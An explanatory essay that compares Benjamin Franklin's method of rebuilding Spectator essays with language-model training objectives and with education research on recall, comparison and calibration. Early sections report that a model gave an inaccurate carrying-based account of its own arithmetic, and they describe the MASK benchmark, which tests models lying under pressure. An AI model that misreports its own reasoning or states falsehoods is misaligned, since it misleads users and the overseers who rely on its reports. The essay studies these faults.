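# Reconstruction and self-comparison as training signals for faithful reasoning in language models

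## The basic exercise and the terms needed to judge it

A learner can study a good piece of work by putting it away, rebuilding it from memory or notes, and comparing the attempt with the original. The differences show what to correct. Several methods for training language models (programs that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time) work in a similar way. The model rebuilds a text, an internal state or a solution, and training uses the mismatch with the original to adjust the model. This kind of training goal is called a reconstruction objective. In self-comparison, a learner or model compares its own attempt with a correct answer, an expert example or a checklist, and uses the difference as feedback. The standard is whatever the attempt is compared with.

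*The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin* describes in detail how Franklin practised the exercise in his youth. He was an apprentice in his brother's Boston printing house, and had been arguing by letter with a friend, John Collins, about whether women should study. Franklin's father found the letters and, without taking sides, told him that his spelling and punctuation were better than Collins's but that his writing was much less elegant, methodical and clear, and showed him several passages as evidence. Around the same time, Franklin bought a single volume of the *Spectator*, a London essay paper of 1711–12, and decided to imitate its writing.

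He took some of the essays, wrote a short hint of the thought in each sentence, and laid the hints aside for a few days. Then, with the book closed, he wrote out each thought in whatever words came to him. He compared the result with the original, "discovered some of my faults, and corrected them." He also found that he lacked a stock of words he could recall quickly. So he turned some of the tales into verse, because metre and rhyme would make him look for other words, waited until he had mostly forgotten the prose, and turned the verse back into prose. He practised arrangement by shuffling his hints, leaving them for some weeks, and trying to put them in the best order before writing any sentences.

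Four things define each version of the exercise: what the learner cannot see, what the learner rebuilds, what serves as the standard and who does the comparing, and what changes afterwards. Franklin mostly varied the first, hiding the wording to practise wording and the order to practise arrangement. He did the comparing alone, which is probably the weak point. He sometimes had "the pleasure of fancying" that he had improved on the original in small matters. He may have been right, but nobody checked, and a writer who cannot yet produce the better sentence may not recognise it either. He corrected his drafts afterwards, but they were disposable, since his aim was to become a better writer.

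### The same four places in machine methods

The blog post *Ben Franklin* compares this routine to the training of ChatGPT-style systems, and the comparison is partly right. In next-token training, the model is given the start of an existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. But the model has no hints to work from, and the training procedure, rather than the model, compares the attempt with the original.

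Reinforcement learning from a reward can train a model without an original text. The model produces its own complete attempt, called a rollout. A scorer gives the rollout a number, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variety, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and reinforces or discourages each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

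Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ], summed over all possible outputs y

It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes the value. Researchers use it as a penalty to keep a model near its starting point, and as a measure of mismatch when one set of predictions serves as the standard for another.

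Six families of machine methods fill Franklin's four places like this:

| Method | Learner cannot see | Learner rebuilds | Standard, and who compares | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franklin's exercise | The essay's wording or order | The essay, from hints | The printed essay; Franklin | The draft, and the writer |
| Round trips (translating there and back) | The original text | The original, from its translation | The original; a similarity measure | The translating model, or nothing if the trip is only a check |
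| Activation explanations | A model's internal state | That state, from a written description | The original state; a distance formula | The describing model and the rebuilding model |
| Prediction of behaviour | The model's answer to an altered question | That answer, from the model's stated reasoning | The actual answer; an automatic match | The reasoning the model writes |
| Self-critique | Often nothing | A judgement or description of its own work | The work itself or a checklist; the model or a grader | The work, or the description |
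| Self-distillation | The correct solution | A solution, token by token | The same model's predictions with the solution in view; KL divergence | The predictions made without it |
| Confidence training | Whether the answer is right | An estimate of the chance of success | Actual success; an answer checker | The stated confidence |

Self-critique is the worst fit because the model often has everything in front of it and rebuilds nothing in Franklin's sense. It belongs with the others because of its entry in the last column. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate training that moves a model's description of itself toward its behaviour from training that moves its behaviour toward the description. If a model claims to check its arithmetic but does not, its developers can train it to stop claiming this or to start checking, and a measure of agreement would give both outcomes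 the same score. Pres and colleagues also advise against optimising agreement alone because it has trivial solutions, such as giving the same wrong answer to every phrasing of a question.

### One answer, five properties

Suppose a model answers 95 to the question 36 + 59, explains that it added the units, carried the one and added the tens, and states that it is 99% sure.

This case is real, except for the 99%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found components that do addition working alongside components that act like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described digit-by-digit carrying and did not mention the lookup.

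Accuracy is whether the answer is correct, and 95 is correct.

Faithfulness is how far a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. The term applies both to explanations given afterwards, such as the carrying story, and to a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues set four conditions. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on something unmentioned, such as a hint in the prompt. The explanation must include all the important causes, though not every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. The carrying story is not very faithful, and it most plainly fails the third condition. The fourth condition fits poorly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately is faithful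 in the ordinary sense of the word. Barez and colleagues partly concede this but still list soundness as necessary. The ordinary sense seems more useful.

Plausibility is how believable an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Schoolbook carrying, for example, looks entirely believable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart, and makes two points that bear on learning by comparison. First, training a system to explain itself using human-written explanations makes its explanations more plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful. Second, human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one.

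An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. Franklin had met a human version of this problem in Collins, who sometimes beat him in argument "more by his fluency than by the strength of his reasons." Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that no method would meet a standard of perfect faithfulness.

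Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The single answer 95 cannot show it. That would take many answers given at 99% confidence, of which about 99 in 100 should be right. Tone is a poor substitute for that count, because someone who is sure can hedge in a way that reads just like real doubt. Franklin, for example, later gave up words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly" in favour of "I conceive" or "it appears to me", and valued the habit because it helped him persuade people. He quoted with approval Alexander Pope's advice "To speak tho' sure, with seeming Diffidence."

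Honesty is reporting what one takes to be true, including about one's own conduct and uncertainty. Whether the model's account of carrying is dishonest depends on what the model can tell about its own computation, which the answer does not reveal. If it has no access to its lookup components and offers the textbook method as its best guess, the report is unfaithful but not dishonest. If it somehow represents the shortcut and describes carrying anyway, the report is also dishonest.

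Testing for honesty therefore requires some independent measure of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has over 1,500 hand-curated examples, including requests for invented statistics and situations that encourage a model to stand by an earlier falsehood. Ren and colleagues found that, among models of early 2025, the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest.

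*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link, across datasets and models, between the unfaithfulness of a chain of thought and whether its answer was correct. A reward for right answers therefore can't be assumed to select for faithful reasoning. But the study also found that unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Explanations may therefore be least trustworthy when the model is uncertain, which is when a reader most wants one.

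### Putting numbers on confidence

Measuring calibration takes a set of questions with known answers and the confidence the model stated on each. Take N questions, write cᵢ for the confidence stated on question i, and let rᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus actual accuracy:

Overconfidence gap = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ rᵢ

A model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chemistry questions. The model's mean stated confidence was 89.7% and its accuracy was 31.0%, a gap of almost 59 percentage points.

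Because the gap is an average, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and taking the size of the mismatch in each. With n_b answers in bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|, summed over the bins

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each individual statement:

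Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better. For the gap, the best value is zero.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, four of the first five and two of the last five. The answers stay fixed, and only the stated confidence varies. Each distinct level of confidence forms its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score |
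| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% on all ten | +0.39 | 0.39 | 0.392 |
| 50% on the first five, 70% on the last five | 0 | 0.30 | 0.290 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the last five | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

In the second row, the model's confidence is 30 points too low on the first five questions and 30 points too high on the last five. These errors cancel in the gap, which is zero, but they still show up in the ECE. In the fourth row, the four right answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each to the Brier total, and the one wrong answer contributes 0.64. The two right answers at 40% contribute 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.16 each. The total is 2.00, and dividing it by the ten questions gives a Brier score of 0.200.

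Only the Brier score separates the last two rows. It is also the only one of the three measures that a model can minimise, on average, solely by stating its actual chance of being right on each question. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues group ECE with the proper scoring rules, but ECE lacks the property. (With only ten questions all of these numbers would be very noisy, so real tests need far more.)

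### What a closer match can mean

The model that states 60% confidence in every answer matches its standard perfectly by one measure, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Every method in the first table is open to the same doubt. An attempt can move closer to a standard because the learner understands more, or because of surface imitation, which is copying the style or form of good work without the ability or knowledge behind it. The comparison alone may not show which has happened.

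In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. They point out that nothing in this objective forces the words to be readable or related in meaning to the state. In principle, a private code would work as well. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, because they want explanations to be more than plausible.

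Franklin's writing also had an unplanned test. He wrote essays in a disguised hand and slipped them at night under the door of the printing house where his brother published a newspaper. He heard his brother's literary friends read the first one aloud, approve of it, and guess only at authors known for learning and ingenuity. Their approval was better evidence than a resemblance to the *Spectator* because the material was new and the judges did not know who wrote it. But it showed only what readers liked, and Franklin later suspected that the judges were not very good. He kept up the anonymous essays until his "small fund of sense for such performances was pretty well exhausted," which suggests, unless he was just being modest, that he ran out of things to say while he could still write well.

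## What learners gain by reconstructing and then comparing

Franklin could not tell whether the rebuilding or the comparing improved his writing. Education researchers have mostly studied the two under separate names, and their experiments give some idea of what each contributes. The researchers usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

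### Rebuilding from memory

Retrieval practice means recalling material without looking at it. Karpicke and Blunt (2011), in *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping*, divided 80 undergraduates into four groups of 20 and had them all read a 276-word text about sea otters for five minutes. One group stopped there, and another read it three more times. A third group kept the text in view and spent 25 minutes drawing a concept map, a diagram with ideas as nodes and the relations between them as lines. The last group spent ten minutes typing everything they could recall, reread the text for five minutes, and then recalled it for another ten.

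A week later, the students answered 14 questions about facts stated in the text and two that required an inference, such as what would happen if sea otters disappeared from their environment. The recall group scored 67%, the repeated readers 49%, the mappers 45% and the single readers 27%. The gap between recall and mapping was d = 1.50, which is very large for an education experiment, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only 20 students.

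The recall group may have done better because its practice was closer to the final test. To check this, Karpicke and Blunt had another 120 students draw a concept map of one text and practise recalling another, then had half of them draw concept maps from memory as the final test. Their maps included 44% of the ideas from the text they had practised recalling and 28% from the text they had mapped (d = 1.01). Recall had about the same advantage on a short-answer test (d = 1.07), and 101 of the 120 students did better on the text they had practised recalling. But the scorers gave one point for each idea on a map, so the map test mostly measured how many ideas students remembered, not how well they had connected them.

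Mintzes and colleagues, who had long worked with concept maps, objected that the students had too little training in mapping, that the one-week delay was short, and that the tests did not capture meaningful learning. Karpicke and Blunt (2011), in *Response to Comment on "Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying"*, replied that they could find no controlled experiment showing that longer training makes mapping more effective, and quoted papers by the objectors and others that described mapping as quick to teach. They also predicted that recall's advantage over mapping would grow with a longer delay, because recall slows forgetting. This is plausible, but they had no results showing it.

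A later objection did more damage. Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz (2023), in *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy*, pointed to the five minutes of rereading between the two recalls. The recall group had gone back to the text to memorise it, and the mapping group had no such period. They repeated the experiment in German with 230 participants, after registering their plan in advance, and added two mapping groups. After the same first five-minute reading, the groups did the following:

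| Next 25 minutes | Factual questions, one week later | Inference questions, one week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall for 10, memorise the text for 5, recall for 10 | 73% | 71% |
| Map for 25 | 59% | 75% |
| Map for 25, including as much information as possible | 62% | 81% |
| Map for 20, including as much as possible, then memorise the map for 5 | 70% | 79% |

Recall again beat mapping alone on factual questions, but the remaining three-point difference was not statistically significant once the mappers also had five minutes to memorise. The recall group did worse than the mapping groups taken together on the inference questions (d = 0.36). There were only two such questions, and Mayrhofer and colleagues warn against reading much into them, but the results do not support the idea that recall produces deeper understanding.

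Mayrhofer and colleagues call the original advantage an artefact, and go on to suggest that retrieval itself does not improve memory when people study texts like these. The first claim looks right for recall against mapping. The second goes further than their data, because they had no group that only read and memorised. Karpicke and Blunt did have something close to one. Their repeated readers spent 20 minutes with the text, twice as long as the recall group, and still scored 18 points lower. (That comparison isn't clean either, since the recall group worked for ten minutes longer in total.)

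Recalling a text probably beats rereading it and does about as well as other demanding work on the text followed by some memorising. Mayrhofer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of classroom studies that found almost no advantage for retrieval over such demanding work (g = 0.095). O'Day and Karpicke (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Retrieval Practice and Concept Mapping*, describe earlier work as showing that retrieval helps "as much as or more than" making concept maps. Students can also combine the two by putting the text away and drawing the map from memory, as they did in Blunt and Karpicke's *Learning With Retrieval-Based Concept Mapping*. Kriechbaum and Bäuml (2025), in *Retrieval Practice "versus" Elaborative Studying With Concept Mapping*, found that both retrieval and concept mapping helped people learn new, related texts.

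### What seeing the original adds

Karpicke and Blunt's version of retrieval practice resembled Franklin's exercise. Students rebuilt the text, reread the original, and rebuilt it again, recalling 64% of the ideas on the first attempt and 81% on the second. Nobody asked them to mark the differences, but they probably looked for what they had forgotten when they reread. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of rebuilding from the benefit of rereading.

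Tullis, Finley and Benjamin (2013), in *Guiding learners to predict the benefits of retrieval*, tested reconstruction without comparison. Students studied 32 pairs of unrelated words, such as viking–napkin. They then saw half of the pairs again. For the other half, they saw only the first word and tried to recall the second, without finding out whether they were right. They recalled about half of these words. The 30 students who took the final test the same day did better on the pairs they had seen again (d = 0.60), while the 30 who took it a day later did better on the pairs they had tried to recall (d = 0.66).

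So an attempt can strengthen memory without any comparison, at least for isolated word pairs and a delay of one day. Presumably it strengthens only what the learner can already retrieve, because a learner who fails to recall a pair and never sees the answer has nothing new to remember. In two other groups, which saw every complete pair again shortly before the final test, the difference between tested and restudied pairs was not significant.

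Students left to themselves tend to stop recalling an item after one success. Ariel and Karpicke (2018), in *Improving Self-Regulated Learning With a Retrieval Practice Intervention*, tried to change this with a short explanation. Sixty undergraduates learned 20 Lithuanian words on a flashcard-like program, choosing whether to study each word, test themselves on it or drop it. Half first read that repeated recall works better than repeated study, saw a graph of earlier students' results, and were advised to recall each word correctly three times. This half remembered 87% of the words at the end of the session, against 64% for the others (d = 0.88). But they also spent about 22 minutes learning, against 16, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

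In a second experiment, with 64 students, the gain was smaller (d = 0.59). A week later, the same students learned a list of Swahili words with no reminder of the advice. Those who had received it still tested themselves more, and they remembered 88% of the new words, compared with 73% for the other students (d = 0.56). Every final test came in the same session as the learning, so the experiments don't show that the students remembered any of the words beyond that session. They also can't separate the effect of recalling an answer from the effect of checking it, because the students asked to see the correct answer after at least 90% of their self-tests.

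### Rebuilding a text in a second language

Dictogloss is a classroom version of Franklin's exercise used by language teachers. The teacher reads a short text aloud, and the learners take notes, rebuild the text together, and compare their version with the original. In theory, trying to express something shows learners what they cannot yet say, so they look for it when they return to the original. Franklin, for example, discovered that he lacked a ready stock of words.

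*Output, Input Enhancement, and the Noticing Hypothesis* (Izumi, 2002) tested this by teaching relative clauses ("the man who called") to adult learners of English. Some learners reconstructed the texts they read, while others read the same texts only for comprehension. Izumi also highlighted the relative clauses for some learners to draw attention to them. Those who reconstructed the texts learned more about relative clauses than those who only read them. Highlighting made learners notice the clauses but led to no measurable gain in learning.

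Both kinds of learner saw the same texts, so this is fairly good evidence that reconstructing a text adds something beyond exposure to it. It also shows that learners can pick up structure as well as wording, because a relative clause is a sentence pattern, not a fixed phrase. However, Izumi had chosen texts that made relative clauses hard to avoid.

In *Output, Noticing, and Learning* (Hanaoka, 2007), 37 Japanese college students wrote a story from a picture prompt and noted the problems they had. They then compared their stories with two model texts by native speakers and rewrote their own, once soon afterwards and once about two months later. The students decided for themselves what to notice, and most of it was vocabulary. They found expressions they had been missing and used them in their new versions. They tended to keep using an expression longer if it solved a problem they had noticed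 while writing.

This is useful learning, and much of what Franklin wanted from the *Spectator* was of the same kind. But surface imitation could also lead students to retell the same story with better phrases. Writing a new story, with no model to borrow from, would be a better test of whether they had become better writers.

### Attempting a problem before seeing the solution

In the experiments so far, the learner had already seen or heard the original, or at least knew what to say. In productive failure, students instead try to solve a problem before learning the concept it requires. For example, they might invent a measure of how consistent an athlete is before any lesson on standard deviation. They usually fail. The teacher then presents the standard method, ideally building the lesson on the students' attempts.

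Across 53 studies with 166 comparisons, learners who tried problems before the lesson did better on average on conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems than those who had the lesson first (pooled g = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The estimate for transfer alone was similar (g = 0.40). The order made no difference to how well learners carried out a taught procedure (g = −0.03). A correction for publication bias raises the main estimate to 0.87, although such corrections normally lower it. The method uses only statistically significant results and tends to overestimate the effect when true effects vary between studies, so 0.36 seems the safer estimate.

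The advantage was larger when the lesson built on students' solutions, which suggests that comparison matters. But the studies that included most of the recommended features were also less controlled. Comparisons between whole classes had 77% of these features on average, while studies that randomly assigned individual students had 32%. Classes can differ in their teachers and in much else besides the order of the lesson.

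Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, suggest why attempting a problem might not be enough. Failing may give students a general sense that they are missing something, without showing them what it is. Comparing their solution with the canonical one can then identify what is missing. In the paper's first experiment, every student attempted the problem, and the teacher compared typical student solutions with the canonical solution either before or after the attempt.

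Loibl and Leuders (2019), in *How to make failure productive*, isolated the effect of comparison more directly. All students first worked on the same problem about comparing fractions, before any teaching. In the lesson afterward, one group saw only correct solutions, a second saw correct and incorrect ones, and a third saw both with prompts to compare them. The prompted students did significantly better on the final test, and thinking through the errors seemed to explain the difference. Without the prompts, students wrote almost entirely about the correct examples.

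This is the best evidence in this literature that comparison adds something to an attempt, but the benefit was significant only for students whose own first attempt had resembled the incorrect examples. Showing a standard answer and a typical mistake may therefore do little for someone who went wrong in a different way. The result also suggests that putting an attempt beside the answer is not enough, because students look at the answer and pass over the mistake.

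If much of the benefit comes from comparison, the attempt may not have to be the learner's own. In *Productive versus vicarious failure*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022) had some students attempt the problem and showed others a fellow student's attempts. The two activities prepared students equally well for the lesson. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, but it counts against the view that learners must struggle personally.

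Wong (2023) disagrees, at least for far transfer (using what one has learned in a distant subject), and argues that learners need to make and correct deliberate errors themselves. These results may not conflict, though, because someone who makes an error deliberately already has the right answer and works out how it differs from a wrong one. That is closer to guided comparison than to failing at an unfamiliar problem.

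Several studies have also found little or no benefit from attempting a problem before the lesson. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found that delaying the lesson did not improve conceptual understanding, and that students who had the lesson first were better at carrying out the procedure. Giving students contrasting cases, which are sets of examples chosen to highlight important features, did not help either. Nachtigall, Serova and Rummel (2020) found no productive-failure effect when students learned social science research methods. *Is Failure Productive?*, a Learning & the Brain post for teachers, describes a study in which German fifth graders learned no more about fractions by struggling first, and another in which only some college biology students gained.

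Younger children may lack the knowledge to make a useful attempt. In the pooled results, the effect for grades 2 to 5 was slightly negative. In a randomised experiment with 71 Year 5 pupils learning about the energy efficiency of lights, those who had the explanation first did better on both familiar and new problems. Pupils had to keep many parts of the material in mind together, which would make an unguided attempt especially hard.

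### Comparison as feedback to oneself

In most of these lessons, a teacher or researcher chose what the students compared. Nicol and McCallum (2022), in *Making Internal Feedback Explicit*, leave more of that choice to the learner. They use the term internal feedback for what learners find out by comparing their work with something else, such as a classmate's essay or a list of criteria. On this view, even a teacher's comment becomes useful only when the student compares it with their own work.

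They had students write an essay, review their classmates' essays, and then write down what they had learned about their own essay from each one. They report that the students produced much of the feedback a teacher would have given, along with some points the teacher did not raise. Loibl and Leuders found that students tend to ignore errors unless someone prompts them, which is a reason to ask for a written comparison. But the comments show what students noticed, and a student can notice a fault without being able to avoid it in the next essay. A classmate's essay is also an uncertain standard, since it may have the same fault or introduce a new one.

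Explaining a difference seems to help learners with similar problems, but less with dissimilar ones. Among 110 students who received feedback on their physics errors, those given structured prompts to explain what had gone wrong gave better explanations and corrected more mistakes. They also did better on new problems that closely resembled the originals, but not on less similar ones. New problems are a more demanding test of depth than a return to the same text or story.

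None of these experiments varied rebuilding and comparison independently. Izumi varied whether learners rebuilt a text, while Loibl and Leuders varied whether they compared solutions after everyone had made an attempt. Tullis and colleagues removed the answer after recall, but tested only memory for word pairs. A direct test would need four groups with equal study time. Half the learners would rebuild the material and half would reread it, and some in each half would also work through the differences between an attempt and the original. The rereaders would need someone else's attempt for this, as in Hartmann and colleagues' experiment. The final test would have to come weeks later and use problems or writing tasks new to the learners.

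## Whether comparison with a correct answer improves learners' self-assessment

A learner who compares an attempt with the original can find out how good the attempt was and how to improve it. People are often bad at judging their own attempts alone. *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education* (de Bruin, Dunlosky and Cavalcanti, 2017) describes a review in which 13 of 20 studies found that physicians' assessments of their own performance had little, no or an inverse relation to what outside observers saw. De Bruin and colleagues explain that people cannot directly inspect the quality of what they know, so they judge it from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, and many of these cues are misleading.

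Rawson and Dunlosky suggested in 2007 that learners have difficulty judging their answers partly because they cannot see the correct one, an explanation that *Expert example standards but not idea unit standards help learners accurately evaluate* (Froese and Roelle, 2022) calls the "absence of standards" hypothesis. If so, showing learners the correct answer should make their judgements more accurate.

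### Grading a finished answer

In Rawson and Dunlosky's experiment, psychology students read six texts, each of which defined four key terms. They then tried to recall each definition and judged how well their answer matched the correct one. Half of them could see the correct definition while judging, and the other half could see only their own answer. The researchers graded the same answers and compared their grades with the students' judgements.

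In later versions of the experiment, students give their answers no credit, partial credit or full credit. Researchers can calculate an overconfidence gap from these grades much as they would from stated probabilities of being right, though the two measures are not quite the same.

Students typically err by giving themselves credit, sometimes full credit, for an answer that is entirely wrong. For example, one term used in this research is proactive interference, which is when "information stored in memory interferes with learning of new information." Suppose a student writes that it is when new learning makes people forget older material. This is backwards, but it came to mind when the student needed a definition, and it uses words similar to those in the correct one. De Bruin and colleagues think students usually make this error because retrieving any definition, whatever its quality, makes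 them feel confident.

A wholly wrong answer deserves no credit, so the average credit students give such answers measures their overconfidence. *Effects of Feedback on Self-Evaluations and Self-Regulation in Elementary School* (van Loon and Roebers, 2017) reports that Rawson and Dunlosky's students gave their wholly wrong answers 55% of full credit on average when they graded without the correct definition, and 25% when they had it. Lipko and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in 13-year-olds, who gave 54% without the definition and 34% with it.

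The hypothesis therefore seems about half right for adults. Seeing the definition more than halved the error, but students still gave a lot of credit to wrong answers with the right one in front of them. Comparing two texts is a skill, and a student who doesn't understand the definition may not see which differences matter.

Dunlosky and colleagues (2011) made the comparison easier with idea-unit standards, which break a definition into the separate ideas that a full answer needs. For proactive interference, the ideas are that (1) stored information (2) interferes with learning (3) something new. The student checks for each idea before grading the whole answer. Dunlosky and colleagues also had students break definitions into ideas themselves, as someone with an ordinary textbook would have to. With idea units, adults' overconfidence about wholly wrong answers fell to between 15% and 22%,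 and 13-year-olds' fell to 28%.

Students were also overconfident when they graded other people's answers, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Poor understanding of the material would distort how they graded both their own answers and other people's.

Van Loon and Roebers tested both kinds of standard on 49 fourth graders and 51 sixth graders in Switzerland. The children studied the definitions of 16 or 18 unfamiliar concepts, each made up of three ideas, and wrote down what they remembered. They scored each answer from zero to three, with one point for each idea they thought they had right. They then saw the correct definitions, either whole or divided into ideas, and scored the same answers again. The table shows how overconfident the children in each age group were about completely wrong answers, with their points converted to percentages.

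| Learners | Without a standard | With a standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| College students | 55% | 25% with full definitions, 15–22% with idea units |
| 13-year-olds | 54% | 34% with full definitions, 28% with idea units |
| Sixth graders | 38% | 22%, both kinds together |
| Fourth graders | 38% | 23%, both kinds together |

The children look better calibrated than the adults, probably because of the grading scale. Van Loon and Roebers point out that students in earlier studies may have chosen "partial credit" to mean "I'm not sure", whereas the children had to count ideas. The scale could also be why dividing the definition into ideas gave the children no extra benefit, since they already had to think in terms of ideas to use it.

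No group of children graded their answers twice without seeing a standard, so some of the change could have come from taking a second look. Van Loon and Roebers' figures also don't quite support their claim that the children's grades became more accurate for every type of answer. Sixth graders first gave answers with two correct ideas an average of 1.97 points, which is almost exactly right, but lowered this to 1.75 after seeing the definitions. Their grades for fully correct answers stayed about half a point too low. The older children seem to have become stricter in general as well as better at spotting mistakes.

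Fourth graders did better in this respect. They lowered the grades they gave wholly wrong answers from 1.14 to 0.69 points and raised those for fully correct answers from 2.43 to 2.75. Stricter grading overall could not explain the higher grades for correct answers.

### Grading new answers without the standard

Outside experiments, learners often lack the correct answer when they most need to judge their attempts. So it matters whether practice comparing attempts with correct answers improves their judgement when no answer is available.

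Nederhand, Tabbers and Rikers (2019), in *Learning to calibrate*, tested this with 122 first-year psychology students and seven texts, the first for practice. After each text, the students recalled four definitions and graded each one without help. Sixty-two students then saw the correct definitions and regraded their answers, while the other 60 went straight to the next text. From the second main text onwards, the two groups' first grades could therefore show whether earlier comparisons had improved self-assessment on new material.

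Nederhand and colleagues measured the average distance between the grades students gave their own answers and the true grades, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error was 0.19 for students who could see the correct definition while grading and 0.28 for students who never saw one. On new texts, before any definition appeared, the error was 0.24 for students who had practised with definitions and 0.28 for the others. This difference was statistically significant but less than half as large as the difference when the definition was visible. On the new texts, students who had practised with definitions were overconfident by 5 percentage points, and the others by 12.

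But the students who saw standards also recalled more. Their answers earned 66% of full credit on average, compared with 59% in the other group. Nederhand and colleagues treat the groups as equal in performance, but this seven-point difference is as large as the difference in overconfidence. Adding each group's overconfidence to its true score shows that both groups gave themselves about 71% on average. The students with standards were therefore less overconfident on average because their answers scored higher, not because they graded themselves more strictly.

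This could also explain some of the difference in error, because students who recalled more judged themselves more accurately in both groups. The analysis separated low, medium and high performers, but it ranked students within their own group, so "low" meant a score of 51% with standards and 44% without. The experiment is some evidence that better judgement carries over to new texts, but the difference in recall between the groups weakens it.

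*Improving calibration over texts by providing standards both with and without idea-units* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of standard on the same texts in an experiment with 127 students. While the standards were in view, students with idea units had an average error of 0.20 and were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 0.24 and 14 points for students with full definitions.

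On the first text, before anyone had seen a standard, the average error was 0.35 in both groups. By the sixth text, it had fallen to about 0.27 among the students who used idea units but was still about 0.34 among those who used full definitions. Nederhand and colleagues suspect that tiredness hurt the last result, since students complained that the experiment seemed never to end. Recall showed no sign of improving from text to text in this experiment, so better recall is unlikely to explain the idea-unit group's progress.

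It is less clear what these students learned. Idea units reveal the marking scheme the researchers used, so students may have learned how the researchers grade, for example that a definition usually needs about three ideas to earn full credit. They may also have learned roughly what grade they usually get and repeated it, which would have worked quite well because the six texts were equally difficult. A model can similarly look calibrated by stating 60% confidence in everything. Using texts of varying difficulty would help to separate these explanations.

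Both experiments took about an hour, and neither tested whether the improvement lasted beyond that. Over longer periods, ordinary feedback has not reliably corrected overconfidence. Nederhand and colleagues cite a study by Foster and colleagues (2017) in which students were still overconfident about their results after 13 exams in the same class. Osterhage (2021) found that many low performers stayed overconfident despite feedback from practice tests. A mark on a practice test shows how many answers were wrong, but students may learn little from it about how to recognise a wrong answer.

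### When the definition is not the answer

Students can check a recalled definition directly against the correct one, but the correct definition is much less useful for judging something they made up themselves. Zamary and colleagues (2016) had students study definitions, make up an example of each concept, and grade their own examples. Showing students the full definitions, or the definitions broken into idea units, did little to improve their grading, and they remained very overconfident.

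An example from Froese and Roelle's later experiment shows the difficulty. To illustrate self-serving bias, the tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on circumstances, a student wrote about a man who lost money on a sports bet and blamed the team for playing badly. The example earned only partial credit because it covered failure but not success. The definition includes both, but the student has to work out what each would look like in a story, and someone who could do that reliably would probably have written a better example.

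Froese and Roelle tested expert-example standards, which are finished examples that deserve full credit. They had 131 university students write examples of eight social psychology concepts with the definitions in view. When grading their own examples, students saw two expert examples of the same concept, idea units, both, or neither.

| Standard | Overconfidence | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
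| None | 28% | 37% |
| Idea units | 29% | 37% |
| Expert examples | 18% | 30% |
| Both | 17% | 28% |

Idea units again made no difference. Expert examples reduced overconfidence by about ten points, mostly when the learners' own examples were wholly or partly wrong. Froese and Roelle conclude that a standard has to be an actual correct response to the task. Their conclusion fits the results so far, although they admit it needs testing on tasks other than writing examples.

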